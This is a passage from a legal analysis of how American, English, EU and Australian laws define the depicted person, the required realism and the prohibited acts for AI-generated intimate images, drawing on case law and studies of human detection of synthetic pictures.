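Plaintiffs usually prove identification by calling witnesses who recognised them, but the recognition must be reasonable. Bertha Aguilar had testified at the 1942 murder trial that inspired the film *Zoot Suit* and sued over a promiscuous character called Bertha. Her one witness had relied on the first name alone, had never seen Aguilar as a teenager, and did not think the actress looked like her. The California Court of Appeal held in *Aguilar v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1985) that this was not enough. It cited an earlier case in which many witnesses had recognised the plaintiff in a short story,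 but he lost because he and the character had too little in common.

Sometimes the audience can narrow a picture down only to a few people. Section 564A of the Restatement lets a member of a group sue if the group is so small that the statement can reasonably refer to her, or if the circumstances point to her in particular. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952), a book made sexual allegations about the staff of a Dallas department store. A federal court allowed claims by salesmen, a group of 25, but dismissed claims by saleswomen, a group of 382. If the colleague posts a faceless nude with the caption "one of the girls in accounts" and three women work there, each of them could probably sue. If he writes "a nurse at the city hospital", probably none of the nurses could.

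### A lookalike in an advertisement

The decided case closest to a chance likeness comes from England. In the summer of 2000, the Sunday Mirror printed a pornographic advertisement for an adult internet service in five consecutive issues. It showed a glamour model, called Miss E in the judgment, who had agreed to the use of her photograph. Miss E looked so much like Kerry O'Shea, a 24-year-old with no connection to the business, that O'Shea's relatives thought the photograph was of O'Shea.

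In *O'Shea v. MGN Ltd and others* (2001), the England and Wales High Court first decided that a jury could find that the advertisement referred to O'Shea. The test was what an ordinary, sensible reader would conclude if he knew that the photograph was her "spit and image". Her relatives' evidence could show only that the resemblance existed and that people who saw the advertisement knew of it. Whether her relatives believed that she worked in pornography was irrelevant to this test, though their disbelief would have reduced her damages. If a jury had found that the advertisement referred to her, the publishers would have been liable under *Hulton* even though they had never heard of her.

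Mr Justice Morland nevertheless dismissed the claim because he thought liability would breach Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A restriction on speech must meet a pressing social need and go no further than necessary. A newspaper could in theory have discovered that a real Artemus Jones existed, but it could never check a photograph against everyone alive. Liability for lookalikes would therefore endanger ordinary news pictures of rioters, football hooligans and people leaving court. Counsel had found only two similar cases anywhere in a century, both unsuccessful, so the judge thought there was little need for the rule. He added that anyone who deliberately used a lookalike to defame someone could be sued for malicious falsehood, a separate tort.

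Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, found it hard to see why the same reasoning should not protect publishers from claims by people who share a name with someone in a story. The judge's answer was that publishers can find namesakes, at least in theory.

Some of this reasoning applies less strongly to generated images. *O'Shea* protected a true photograph of a woman who had consented to it, and a judgment for O'Shea would have made it risky to publish Miss E's own picture. The chance likeness shows no real model, and its maker could replace the face in seconds. Face-search software has also made it easier to look for a match, but it finds only people whose photographs are in the database. A database covering most private individuals would threaten privacy far more than an occasional accidental resemblance. The judge's main objection therefore still has force, at least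 for someone who has no reason to suspect that the woman exists.

### The wording of the statutes

Statutes on synthetic images mostly have their own definitions. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 119–12* (2025), the TAKE IT DOWN Act, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online without consent. These include "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made intimate images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* created section 325E.91, which has prohibited nudification services since August 2026. *Section 52-C* of New York's Civil Rights Law (New York State Senate) lets people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves. California's equivalent is section 1708.86 of its Civil Code, which the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) amended. In England and Wales, section 66B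 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers sharing an intimate image.

| Law | How it describes the depicted person | Whose recognition counts |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Someone who appears "in whole or in part" and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" is displayed in connection with the image | Not specified |
| Minnesota | Someone identifiable "from the image itself" or from "personal information displayed in connection with the image" | Under the first option, the depicted person's own or anyone else's |
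| New York | Someone who "appears, as a result of digitization," to give a performance she did not give, or who appears in an altered version of her own | Not specified |
| California | Someone "portrayed" in sexually explicit material "as a result of digitization" | Not specified |
| England and Wales | Another person whom the photograph or film "shows, or appears to show" | Not specified |

The federal definition has two conditions, both of which must be met. Its examples of a distinguishing characteristic are "a unique birthmark or other recognizable feature". These are features of the body, so a court might decide that the office worker's desk or jewellery does not qualify as one, even though either could identify her under *Bindrim*.

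California's definition once used much the same words as New York's, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621*, an analysis of the 2025 bill. The older definition began with someone who "appears, as a result of digitization". The newer one, as the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) summarises it, covers anyone "portrayed" in the material. Under New York's wording, the colleague could argue that a woman who is just standing naked is not giving a "performance". California's change removes that argument. But "portrayed" is also ambiguous, since it could refer either to the person viewers see or to the person the maker had in mind.

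### When only the victim recognises herself

Suppose the colleague nudifies a holiday photograph of the office worker and blurs her face. Nobody in the chat recognises her, but she recognises the picture at once because she remembers the beach and still has the original.

She cannot win a defamation claim, because defamation law protects her reputation among other people. She may do better under privacy law. In July 1977 Susan Cohen and her four-year-old daughter were bathing naked in a stream near Woodstock, New York, when a man photographed them from behind. A company used the picture to advertise a cellulite treatment, and Cohen's husband came across it in a magazine. Cohen and her daughter sued under section 51 of the Civil Rights Law, New York's statute on the commercial use of a person's likeness.

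In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals held that a jury could find a mother and daughter identifiable from a photograph that showed neither face. It pointed to their hair, bone structure, body contours, stature and posture. A picture of an ordinary hand or foot would not have been enough. In the court below, Justice Asch had written in a separate opinion that nothing in the photograph distinguished the pair from "millions of other people".

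In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc*, the higher court did not decide whether it would have been enough for Cohen to recognise herself, because neither she nor her daughter had given evidence of recognising themselves. Justice Silverman, concurring in the lower court, had argued that it would be enough. He reasoned that defamation concerns what others think of the plaintiff, whereas the privacy statute protects her own "sentiments, thoughts and feelings".

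Minnesota's statute expressly adopts Silverman's position by counting identification "by the person depicted in the image". The TAKE IT DOWN Act could have the same result if an image shows a birthmark that only the woman depicted knows about, because its definition does not require anyone else to recognise her. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, but psychological harm to her would count.

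A drafter might worry that people will see themselves in pictures that have nothing to do with them. The actress Lindsay Lohan did something like this when she sued the makers of *Grand Theft Auto V* over a fictional actress in the game and artwork of a blonde woman in a red bikini taking a selfie. The New York Court of Appeals rejected her claim in *Lohan v Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc* (2018) because it saw only a generic "twenty something" woman with no particular identifying features.

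Silverman's rule guards against such claims by applying only if the picture really is of the plaintiff. That is a matter of fact for a photograph, since somebody stood in front of the camera, and for a nudified picture, since the software started from a photograph of somebody. But a picture generated from a text description may have no such starting point, and then only its resemblance to the plaintiff makes it a picture of her. A drafter could therefore accept the victim's own recognition if the maker used her photograph, or a model trained on photographs of her, and otherwise require that other people recognize her.

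### A name beside a generic body

The colleague might instead generate a headless nude of nobody in particular and post it with the office worker's full name. Defamation law can cover this, because a name identified the plaintiff in *Hulton* and a reasonable viewer may believe the caption. New York's privacy statute is narrower because, under *Cohen*, the published material must identify the plaintiff by itself. A caption might therefore help her, but a remark the colleague made at lunch probably would not.

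The TAKE IT DOWN Act may not cover a nude image that is linked to a real person only by a name in its caption. The Act requires a face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic to be "displayed in connection with" the image. That phrase is broad enough to include text beside the image, but a name is an odd example of a distinguishing characteristic. Defence lawyers could also point to the federal civil statute on intimate images that Congress passed in 2022, which covers people who can be identified from information shown with the image. Congress left that wording out of the 2025 crime, which suggests that the crime is narrower.

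Minnesota's definition does include personal information, but the statute would probably not apply either. Software "nudifies" only if it shows an intimate part that was missing from an original picture of an identifiable person, and the colleague never used an original picture of her. A drafter therefore has to read the definition of the person together with the definition of the image.

New York's section 52-c has more suitable wording for this case. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*, "digitization" includes realistically depicting computer-generated nude body parts "as the nude body parts of the depicted individual". A caption can arguably present the body parts as that person's. The British phrase "appears to show" allows a similar argument, though a defendant could reply that the photograph itself must create the appearance.

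### A face from one person and a body from another

All the statutes in the table can cover a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic performer's body. New York's definition addresses her most directly, because it covers presenting the nude body parts "of another human being" as hers. She meets the federal definition because she appears "in part" and her face is visible.

The performer is in a weaker position because the software has removed her face, and most viewers will not know that any of the picture is hers. *Cohen* helps her if someone who knows her could recognise her body, and a distinctive tattoo or birthmark could satisfy the federal definition. But for adults, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires that the person did not voluntarily expose what the picture shows "in a public or commercial setting". A performer who made the original film for sale did that, so the crime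 would probably not cover her, although she never agreed to appear with somebody else's face. A legislature that wants to protect her would have to provide for her separately.

### The chance likeness

A user may post an AI image of a woman he thinks is invented, and a real woman's friends may recognise her in it. Under American defamation law, she would have to prove that they reasonably thought he meant her and that he was at least negligent, and both would be difficult to prove. In England, *O'Shea* would probably defeat her claim.

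The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to someone who "knowingly" publishes a digital forgery of an identifiable individual, but it does not define "knowingly." The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the term usually requires actual awareness of the nature of the material, although courts have sometimes accepted deliberate ignorance. If someone knowingly publishes an AI-generated nude but doesn't know that it shows a real person, his liability depends on whether the Act requires him to know that too.

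A Supreme Court decision on identity theft suggests that a defendant is guilty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act only if he knew the image showed a real person. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), a man had given his employer false identity numbers that turned out to belong to real people. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" used another person's identification, and the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's. If courts read the TAKE IT DOWN Act the same way, an accidental resemblance is not a crime.

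The state laws would probably produce the same result by other means. Minnesota's statute requires an original image. Before the 2025 amendments, California's applied only if the person who created and disclosed the material knew or should have known that the depicted person had not consented, and a user who thinks that nobody is depicted has no reason to consider consent. The British offence is less clear. The sharer must act intentionally and lack a reasonable belief that the person depicted consents. Someone who doesn't know that she exists has no belief about her consent, so he is protected only if courts require him to have known that the picture appeared to show a real person.

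### Prompt, source photograph or viewer

A drafter could try to avoid these problems by looking at how someone made the picture instead of who appears in it. The simplest evidence is the prompt, and the company behind a closed model can check every prompt for names. But a name is poor evidence of who appears in the result, since the model usually can't draw a private person from her name alone, and thousands of people may share it. Checking for names would also miss the bikini edit, where the stranger could have asked the chatbot to change the clothes in the attached photograph without naming anyone. People who have built a variant of a model to produce one particular woman don't need to type her name either.

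The source photograph is better evidence of who is depicted. If a user uploads a picture of a clothed woman and asks for a nude, the result is meant to look like her, and the service can know this without knowing who she is. Minnesota's wording depends on this link between the upload and the result. The service would have to know only that the upload appears to show a real person. Software can detect this fairly well, but it can't reliably distinguish a photograph of a real woman from a realistic generated image, or determine whether the user is the woman in the picture. This approach mainly misses pictures made from text alone, including realistic nudes of celebrities whom the model learned to draw during training.

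A test based on whether viewers recognise the depicted person covers all these cases. It also best matches the harm to her, which comes from being recognised, whatever the user typed. But it is the hardest test for a developer to apply in advance. The company can't know whether the office worker's colleagues will recognise her face, and it would need a photograph of everyone to rule out every accidental resemblance. The developer of an open model doesn't see the prompt, the source photograph or the result.

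These difficulties are a reason to keep identification separate from fault. A picture can count as depicting the office worker if viewers reasonably take it to show her, based on the image and anything shown with it. If the maker started from her photograph, her own recognition can be enough. The prompt and the source photograph are then evidence of what the maker or the company knew about her. Under this approach, the chance likeness depicts the stranger if viewers reasonably take it to show her, but the user is not liable for posting it.

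His position changes if she writes to him and proves the resemblance. He then knows that viewers think the picture shows a real woman and that she objects to it, and a statute could make him liable if he leaves it online. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a related procedure for platforms. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, an identifiable individual can send a platform a signed request stating a good-faith belief that the publication was not consensual, and the platform must remove the image within 48 hours. She does not have to show that anyone meant to depict her. However, the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", not digital forgeries, so the Service warns that a court might limit them to authentic images.

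## Defining how realistic the image must be

Most laws on synthetic intimate images cover a picture only if it looks real, so one that clearly identifies the office worker can still fall outside them. This requirement excludes the satirical drawing and, depending on its wording, may also exclude the labelled nude.

### The wording of the tests

Under the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an intimate picture is a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual. The Act does not mention labels or watermarks. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would let depicted people sue in federal court, uses the same test but adds that labels, disclosures and context make no difference. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026. wtfvote.us's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*,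 which tracks the bill, lists its latest action as "Held at the desk", meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee.

The Minnesota Legislature requires the picture to be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the intimate body part belongs to the depicted person.

Whether English law covers an intimate fake depends on what the image appears to be. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which created the offence of making an intimate fake, covers an image that "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film" of the person. The offences of sharing and threatening to share cover computer-made images that appear to be a photograph or film, according to wording quoted by SWGfL, a British online-safety charity. Neither definition refers to a reasonable viewer or to labels.

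Article 5 of EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise publishing certain material that makes it appear as though a person is engaged in sexually explicit activities. An introductory recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, says the offence should include deepfakes that "would falsely appear to other persons to be authentic or truthful" (Council of the European Union, 2024). Because the recital gives deepfakes only as an example, a national court could also apply the offence to less convincing images.

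The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty for platforms does not specify how realistic an image must be. It applies to any "intimate visual depiction", which the Act defines to include digital forgeries. A platform might therefore have to remove an obvious fake even if posting it was not a crime. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, also finds that the removal system may cover more than the Act's criminal provisions, although a court could limit it to authentic images.

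In 2022, Congress created a federal right to sue over intimate images, and the same doubt affects it. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, says it is unsettled whether the right covers forgeries. Congress later created separate crimes for authentic images and forgeries without amending the right to sue, which suggests that the right covers only authentic images. But the 2025 definition treats a forgery as an intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the right covers forgeries too.

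### Looking like a photograph and being believed

A picture can look exactly like a photograph without anyone believing it is one. The labelled nude is an example, and a photorealistic picture of the councillor standing naked on the moon would be another.

Defamation law protects reputation, so it depends on whether viewers believe what the image shows. A legislature that considers the depiction itself to be the wrong does not have this reason to require belief. If it requires belief anyway, a clear label becomes a defence again.

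According to the Centre Hubertine Auclert (2022), a French gender equality organisation, France's general offence on photomontages applied only if the fake was not obvious or had not been expressly disclosed. France has since added a separate offence for sexual montages.

### Labels, captions and informed audiences

If the colleague faced charges under the TAKE IT DOWN Act over the labelled nude, he could argue that the words "AI-generated" are part of the picture "as a whole", and that an authentic photograph would not have them written across it. The prosecutor could reply that people can write on authentic photographs too. Someone disguising a real nude might add exactly those words, so a viewer cannot tell from the label whether the picture is authentic. The prosecutor's argument is better, but the Act leaves room for doubt, and courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute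 in the defendant's favour.

A caption that says "fake" should help the colleague less, because it is not part of the picture. When Congress defined who is identifiable, it referred to features "displayed in connection with" the image. It left that phrase out of the realism test, which suggests that a court applying the test should ignore what surrounds the image.

For the same reason, it should not matter if the colleague told everyone at lunch that he had made the picture. The test refers to a reasonable person, not to the members of the chat. If context counted, the Act would not cover any fake posted directly under the original photograph, as Grok's edits on X were.

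Minnesota's law would hardly work if the reasonable person were assumed to know how the image was made, because a customer who asks a nudification service for a nude knows that the software invented it. The reasonable person must therefore be someone who sees only the image. A company could still stamp "AI-generated" on every picture and argue that no reasonable person would believe the body was real. The words "so realistic that" base the test on the quality of the picture, which is a good reason to disregard the stamp, but the statute does not expressly require this.

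A visible watermark raises the same problem as a label if it clearly identifies the picture as synthetic. A small company logo in the corner identifies it less clearly, since viewers may not notice the logo or know what it means. Invisible watermarks and Content Credentials, which are software-readable records of a file's origin, should make no difference because they do not change what a person sees, though they may help to prove that a picture is fake.

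The English wording is clearer about the labelled nude. The image still appears to "include" a photograph when words are written across it. Under the Act, whether the person shown appears to be an adult also depends on "the impression conveyed by the image", which suggests that appearance generally depends on the picture itself rather than on a caption or what viewers have heard.

Under the EU recital, the colleague could argue that his label prevented the picture from falsely appearing authentic. The EU's AI Act gives a reason to reject this argument. It defines a deepfake in very similar words and requires people to disclose that deepfakes are artificial, as the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*. If a label stopped a picture from being a deepfake, the labelling rule would no longer apply to it, so the definition makes sense only if it describes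 the picture without its label. A court could read the directive the same way. But the directive covers only conduct likely to cause serious harm, so a defendant could still argue that the label made such harm unlikely.

The DEFIANCE bill removes most of this uncertainty. A defendant might still argue that its clause on labels applies only to pictures that first pass the realism test, and that a watermark makes his picture fail. But a court should reject that interpretation because it would give the clause no effect. A defendant could also argue that the identical test in the TAKE IT DOWN Act must take labels into account, since otherwise the Senate would not have needed the clause. The clause is weak evidence about the earlier Act, because only the Senate has passed the bill, and legislators often spell out what they think a court should conclude anyway.

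### Small errors and cartoon styles

Image generators sometimes produce a sixth finger or an earring that merges into the skin. Read literally, "indistinguishable" would excuse the person responsible for an image with one such error, since a viewer who spotted it could tell the image was fake. The phrase "viewed as a whole" suggests that the error would not excuse them, because it makes the overall impression what matters.

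Visible errors in an image can also make proof harder. A prosecutor has to show that the image is fake, and an expert can help by pointing out a sixth finger. But the same testimony helps the defendant argue that people could tell it was fake. The prosecutor would do better to rely on the original photograph or the software's records.

An image with a misshapen hand can meet Minnesota's test more easily, because a viewer might notice the hand and still believe that the breasts are the woman's own. It can probably meet the English test most easily, because it still appears to be a photograph.

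None of the three tests covers a picture that is obviously a drawing throughout, but a picture that mixes photograph and drawing is harder to classify. If a critic pastes a photograph of a politician's face onto a naked cartoon body, the result includes a photograph of the politician and arguably appears to show him naked. The English offence of making such an image might therefore apply even though nobody could believe the image was real. The critic would then have to prove that he had a reasonable excuse.

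### How well people recognise generated images

The American tests depend on what a reasonable person could tell, and researchers have measured what ordinary people can tell. The results vary widely.

The experiments closest to the office worker's situation used pictures of real people. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT produce new pictures of 100 celebrities, then adjusted the brightness and blur to match real photographs. The 115 participants judged whether pictures were real or synthetic and were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. They usually answered "real photo", and the researchers estimated that they recognised only about 32% of the synthetic pictures.

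Knowing the celebrity's face well did not help people spot the fakes. When a separate group of 127 people saw each picture between two real photographs of the same person, accuracy rose only to 58%. This suggests the office worker's colleagues might not detect a fake even though they see her every day.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found much higher accuracy. Their 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits, some photographs and others made by two image generators available in July 2025, and were right 85.2% of the time on average. Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade among participants using phones and two among those using computers.

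The choice of pictures explains some of the difference between studies. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used pictures chosen to be difficult, and its 165 users were right 54% of the time on average. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) analysed about 287,000 judgements from over 12,500 participants in an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time.

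In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* reports more than 50,000 participants. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%, so a court can learn little from the average about a particular image.

Newer software may also make the higher figures obsolete. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people on pictures of objects such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% on pictures from the two strongest generators. The study did not test faces or bodies, which people may judge differently.

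None of these experiments tested nudified photographs. Those could be harder to detect than wholly generated pictures, because the face and background came from a camera. But a whole body gives the software more opportunities for error. The image that 99% of people recognised as AI-generated in *Characterizing Photorealism* showed a full body.

### What the measurements mean for a reasonable person

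If most people cannot tell generated pictures from photographs, almost any photorealistic nude meets the federal test. The test then excludes little except drawings and clumsy fakes, and a legislature concerned with dignity should probably want that result.

But a defendant could use Kim and Kim's results to argue that a reasonable person can usually recognise an AI-generated image. Liability might then depend on which software he chose. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports human accuracy of 80.4% for ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% for Imagen 3. A defendant should not escape liability because people recognise his program's pictures slightly more often. Liability also should not depend on whether the reasonable person is 25 and using a computer or 65 and using a phone.

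The experiments are a poor model of ordinary viewing. Participants knew that some pictures were fake and were looking for signs of it, and two-thirds of the pictures in the pool for Kim and Kim's study were fake. Someone who opens a workplace chat has no such warning. Jurors have more warning than the participants, because they know from the start that the prosecutor says the picture is fake. A judge could therefore tell them to consider how the picture would look to someone with no particular reason to suspect it.

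A reasonable person might also have detection software, but its results are no more stable. *Frontier vision-language models* found that leading AI models now beat young adults at detecting generated portraits. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested never labeled an authentic photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the pictures from the generator whose images were hardest to identify. The federal test concerns how a picture looks to a person, so software's ability to identify it as fake should not count against the person depicted.

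Better fakes affect the federal and Minnesota tests differently. If a viewer cannot tell whether a nude is authentic, it meets the federal test of being indistinguishable from an authentic one. Minnesota's test depends on belief, and a sensible person who knows that she cannot tell may not believe the picture is real. As fakes become more common, Minnesota's statute could become harder to apply to the most realistic pictures. This may not be a problem yet, because Kramer's participants still tended to assume that pictures were real. A drafter can avoid the problem by requiring that the picture look like a photograph and leaving out any mention of belief.

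### Whether to require realism at all

The best reason for a realism threshold is that it protects satirical drawings before a court has to interpret them. A critic can see before posting a drawing that it does not look like a photograph, and a judge can dismiss the case without deciding whether the joke was fair. Other provisions also protect satire, but less predictably. The federal crime does not apply to depictions of "a matter of public concern", and the EU directive allows for freedom of expression and the arts, but a critic who relied on these would need a court to assess what the drawing meant and why it mattered.

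The usual counterexample is a nude image labelled as fake. The office worker's colleagues still see the image as her naked body, and Kugler and Pace found that a label did not make such videos seem less wrongful to the public. The DEFIANCE bill includes a finding that labels do not mitigate the harm. This is a strong objection to a test of whether viewers believe the image is real, but not to a threshold based on photographic appearance, which the labelled nude meets.

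Stylised pictures are a more serious problem. If the colleague runs the nude through a cartoon filter, it no longer looks like a photograph, but everyone in the chat may still recognise the office worker and laugh at her, and she may feel almost as humiliated. The filter takes seconds to apply, so a realism threshold gives people who want to humiliate someone an easy way to avoid the statute.

A legislature could cover the filtered nude by dropping the realism threshold for sexual pictures made from a private person's photograph. That would not affect the politician's critic, but it would cover a crude caricature that a friend made for a birthday card, and courts would have to decide who counts as a private person. For most statutes, it is safer to cover a picture that appears to be or include a photograph or film of the person, regardless of labels, captions, context and minor errors, and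 to leave the filtered nude to the emotional distress tort. The office worker would then have to prove severe distress, which she would not have to do if her colleague had not used the filter.

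## Defining the content, the prohibited act and consent

A drafter has to decide what an image must show, what the defendant must have done with it, and what the depicted person must have agreed to. Most laws on intimate images probably do not cover the bikini edit, because the woman is still wearing something, even though the edit looks like a photograph and anyone reading the thread can tell who she is. Many of these laws also do not cover the nude, because the colleague has not published it.

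### What the image must show

The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its list of content from a 2022 federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. An image is intimate if it shows someone's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, the nipple of a female past puberty, sexual fluids on or coming from someone's body, or sexually explicit conduct. Congress mistakenly listed sexually explicit conduct as a way of displaying fluids, so a defendant could argue that a sexual act counts only when fluids are visible. A court would probably disregard the error, and the DEFIANCE bill would correct it.

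The word "uncovered" excludes the bikini edit and makes see-through clothing uncertain. If a chatbot puts the woman in a transparent top, the stranger can argue that her nipples are covered, and a prosecutor can respond that a transparent top covers nothing. The list's entry on bodily fluids doesn't require nudity, so it includes a picture of a fully dressed woman with semen on her face. A user who asks the chatbot for icing instead should still be liable if viewers would take the result for semen, because the statute concerns what the image depicts.

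English law goes further on clothing. Under section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, an image shows someone in an "intimate state" if it shows a sexual act, exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, or the person using the toilet. Body parts count as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. An ordinary bikini probably falls outside the definition because it is not underwear, even though it covers about as much, but a thong that leaves the buttocks bare probably falls within it. As enacted in 2023, the section does not mention fluids, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the picture shows something a reasonable person would consider sexual.

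Australia's Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 covers material that appears to show an adult's sexual organs, anal region or female breasts, or an adult in a sexual pose or activity. Including poses matters for chatbots because users often ask them to change a person's posture as well as their clothes. The Online Safety Act 2021, a separate Australian law that imposes civil penalties, also treats some images as intimate if they show a person without religious or cultural attire that she always wears in public. Using software to remove a headscarf could therefore create an intimate image of one woman but not of another.

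EU Directive 2024/1385 is narrower for fakes than for real images. Member states must criminalise publishing real images of a person's intimate parts or sexual activities, but for altered or generated material the directive mentions only sexually explicit activities. A national law that copied the directive word for word might therefore not cover a colleague's fake nude of an office worker if the picture shows her just standing there. The directive sets a minimum, so national legislatures can also criminalise fake nudes.

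| Law | A standing nude | Nipples visible through clothing | Sexual fluid on a clothed person | The bikini edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal list | Covered | Uncertain | Covered | Not covered |
| England and Wales | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| Australia's 2024 crime | Covered | Probably covered | Uncertain | Covered only if the pose is sexual |
| EU directive, for fakes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Uncertain | Not covered |

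None of these laws covers the bribe clip. Adding crimes to the list of content would be a mistake, because one rule on labels would not suit both a fake bribe and a fake nude. A label matters much more for the bribe. The NO FAKES bill would cover the clip instead. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), the bill would make platforms remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed.

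A definition that lists body parts is easy for a jury to apply, but it describes only the finished picture. The woman in the bikini edit objects to the difference between her own picture and the stranger's edited version, so a law meant to protect her has to refer to that difference.

### The crimes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress created separate offences for authentic images and digital forgeries, and for images of adults and images of minors. In each case the defendant must have knowingly published the image using an online service. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress.

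| Image | What else the prosecutor must prove | Maximum prison term for publishing | Maximum for threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic, of an adult | The defendant knew or should have known that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image; she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting; it is not a matter of public concern; and the defendant intended harm or the publication caused it | 2 years | 2 years |
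| Forgery, of an adult | She did not consent to publication; the other three elements are the same | 2 years | 18 months |
| Authentic, of a minor | The defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | 3 years | 3 years |
| Forgery, of a minor | The same | 3 years | 30 months |

For forgeries, the Act's test is whether the depicted person agreed to the publication, because it would not make sense to test for an expectation of privacy in a scene that never took place. The Act does not list lack of consent as an element for authentic images of adults.

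Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count, which makes the harm element easier to prove than it may appear. A colleague who meant the nude as a joke is therefore still liable if it distresses the office worker. Jess Miers, a law professor writing on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the Act does not specify who must suffer the harm, so prosecutors might rely on other people's moral offence. This is a fair criticism of the wording on intended harm, but it is wrong about actual harm, which the Act limits to harm "to the identifiable individual".

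The offences involving minors depend on motive instead. They mainly extend the law to simple nudity, because the Act excludes images that already count as child pornography under federal law. Miers fears that a family's bathtub photograph with a mocking caption could lead to a charge. That concern is much weaker for forgeries, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to fake a real child's nudity.

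Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that its ordinary meaning is to make something generally known, so a court might decide that emailing a picture to one person is not publishing. But one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under another part of the same statute. The office worker's case falls between these because her colleague used a private chat with a dozen members. If the court finds the word ambiguous, it may have to adopt the meaning that favours the colleague. A drafter can avoid this argument by using "disclose", which the 2022 statute defines to include transferring an image or making it accessible.

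The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, and he harassed his victims through calls, texts and posts. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years, so the sentence must mostly reflect the other crimes. The case therefore gives little idea of what would happen to someone who shared one picture.

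Strahler's case also shows why threats need their own offence. Court Watch quotes texts in the criminal complaint telling a woman to send a picture of her breasts within an hour, or the image she had been sent would go to her friends, family and co-workers. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026) calls this "synthetic coercion", because the victim fears that others will believe something that never happened. The article argues that the harm begins with the threat, before anything reaches a platform that could remove it. Section 66B of the 2003 Act covers images that only appear to show the victim, and a prosecutor need not prove that the threatened image exists, so the article overstates its case when it describes English sexual offences law as tied to authentic images.

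### Making, asking for and keeping an image

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply to a man who makes an intimate AI image of a colleague and keeps it to himself. England and Wales now criminalise both making such an image of an adult and asking for one, unless the defendant reasonably believed that the person consented or the defendant had another reasonable excuse. The offence of asking suits chatbots well, because a man who types a request into Grok could argue that Grok made the picture, but he cannot deny having asked for it. He can be guilty even if the chatbot refuses, because the request itself is the offence.

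In Australia, someone who transmits sexual material without consent faces up to six years in prison. Having created or altered the material is an aggravating factor that raises the maximum to seven years, but making such material without sharing it is not an offence under the 2024 Act. The EU directive requires member states to punish producing or altering an image only if the person then makes it accessible to the public. It also covers threats to do so if the purpose is to coerce someone.

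None of these laws makes it a crime for an adult merely to have a synthetic nude of another adult. A law against possession calls for caution because everyone in the workplace chat has the colleague's picture on their phone, whether or not they wanted it, and the office worker may need them to keep it as evidence. Such a law would have to distinguish people who sought out the image from people who only received it.

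### Suing under federal law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the office worker no right to sue, although a court that convicts her colleague must order him to compensate her losses. The 2022 statute does let people sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) describes it as the first federal law aimed at the unauthorised spread of private, intimate images of both adults and children. A plaintiff must show that the defendant disclosed the image knowing she had not consented, or recklessly disregarding whether she had. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and the court can let her use a pseudonym.

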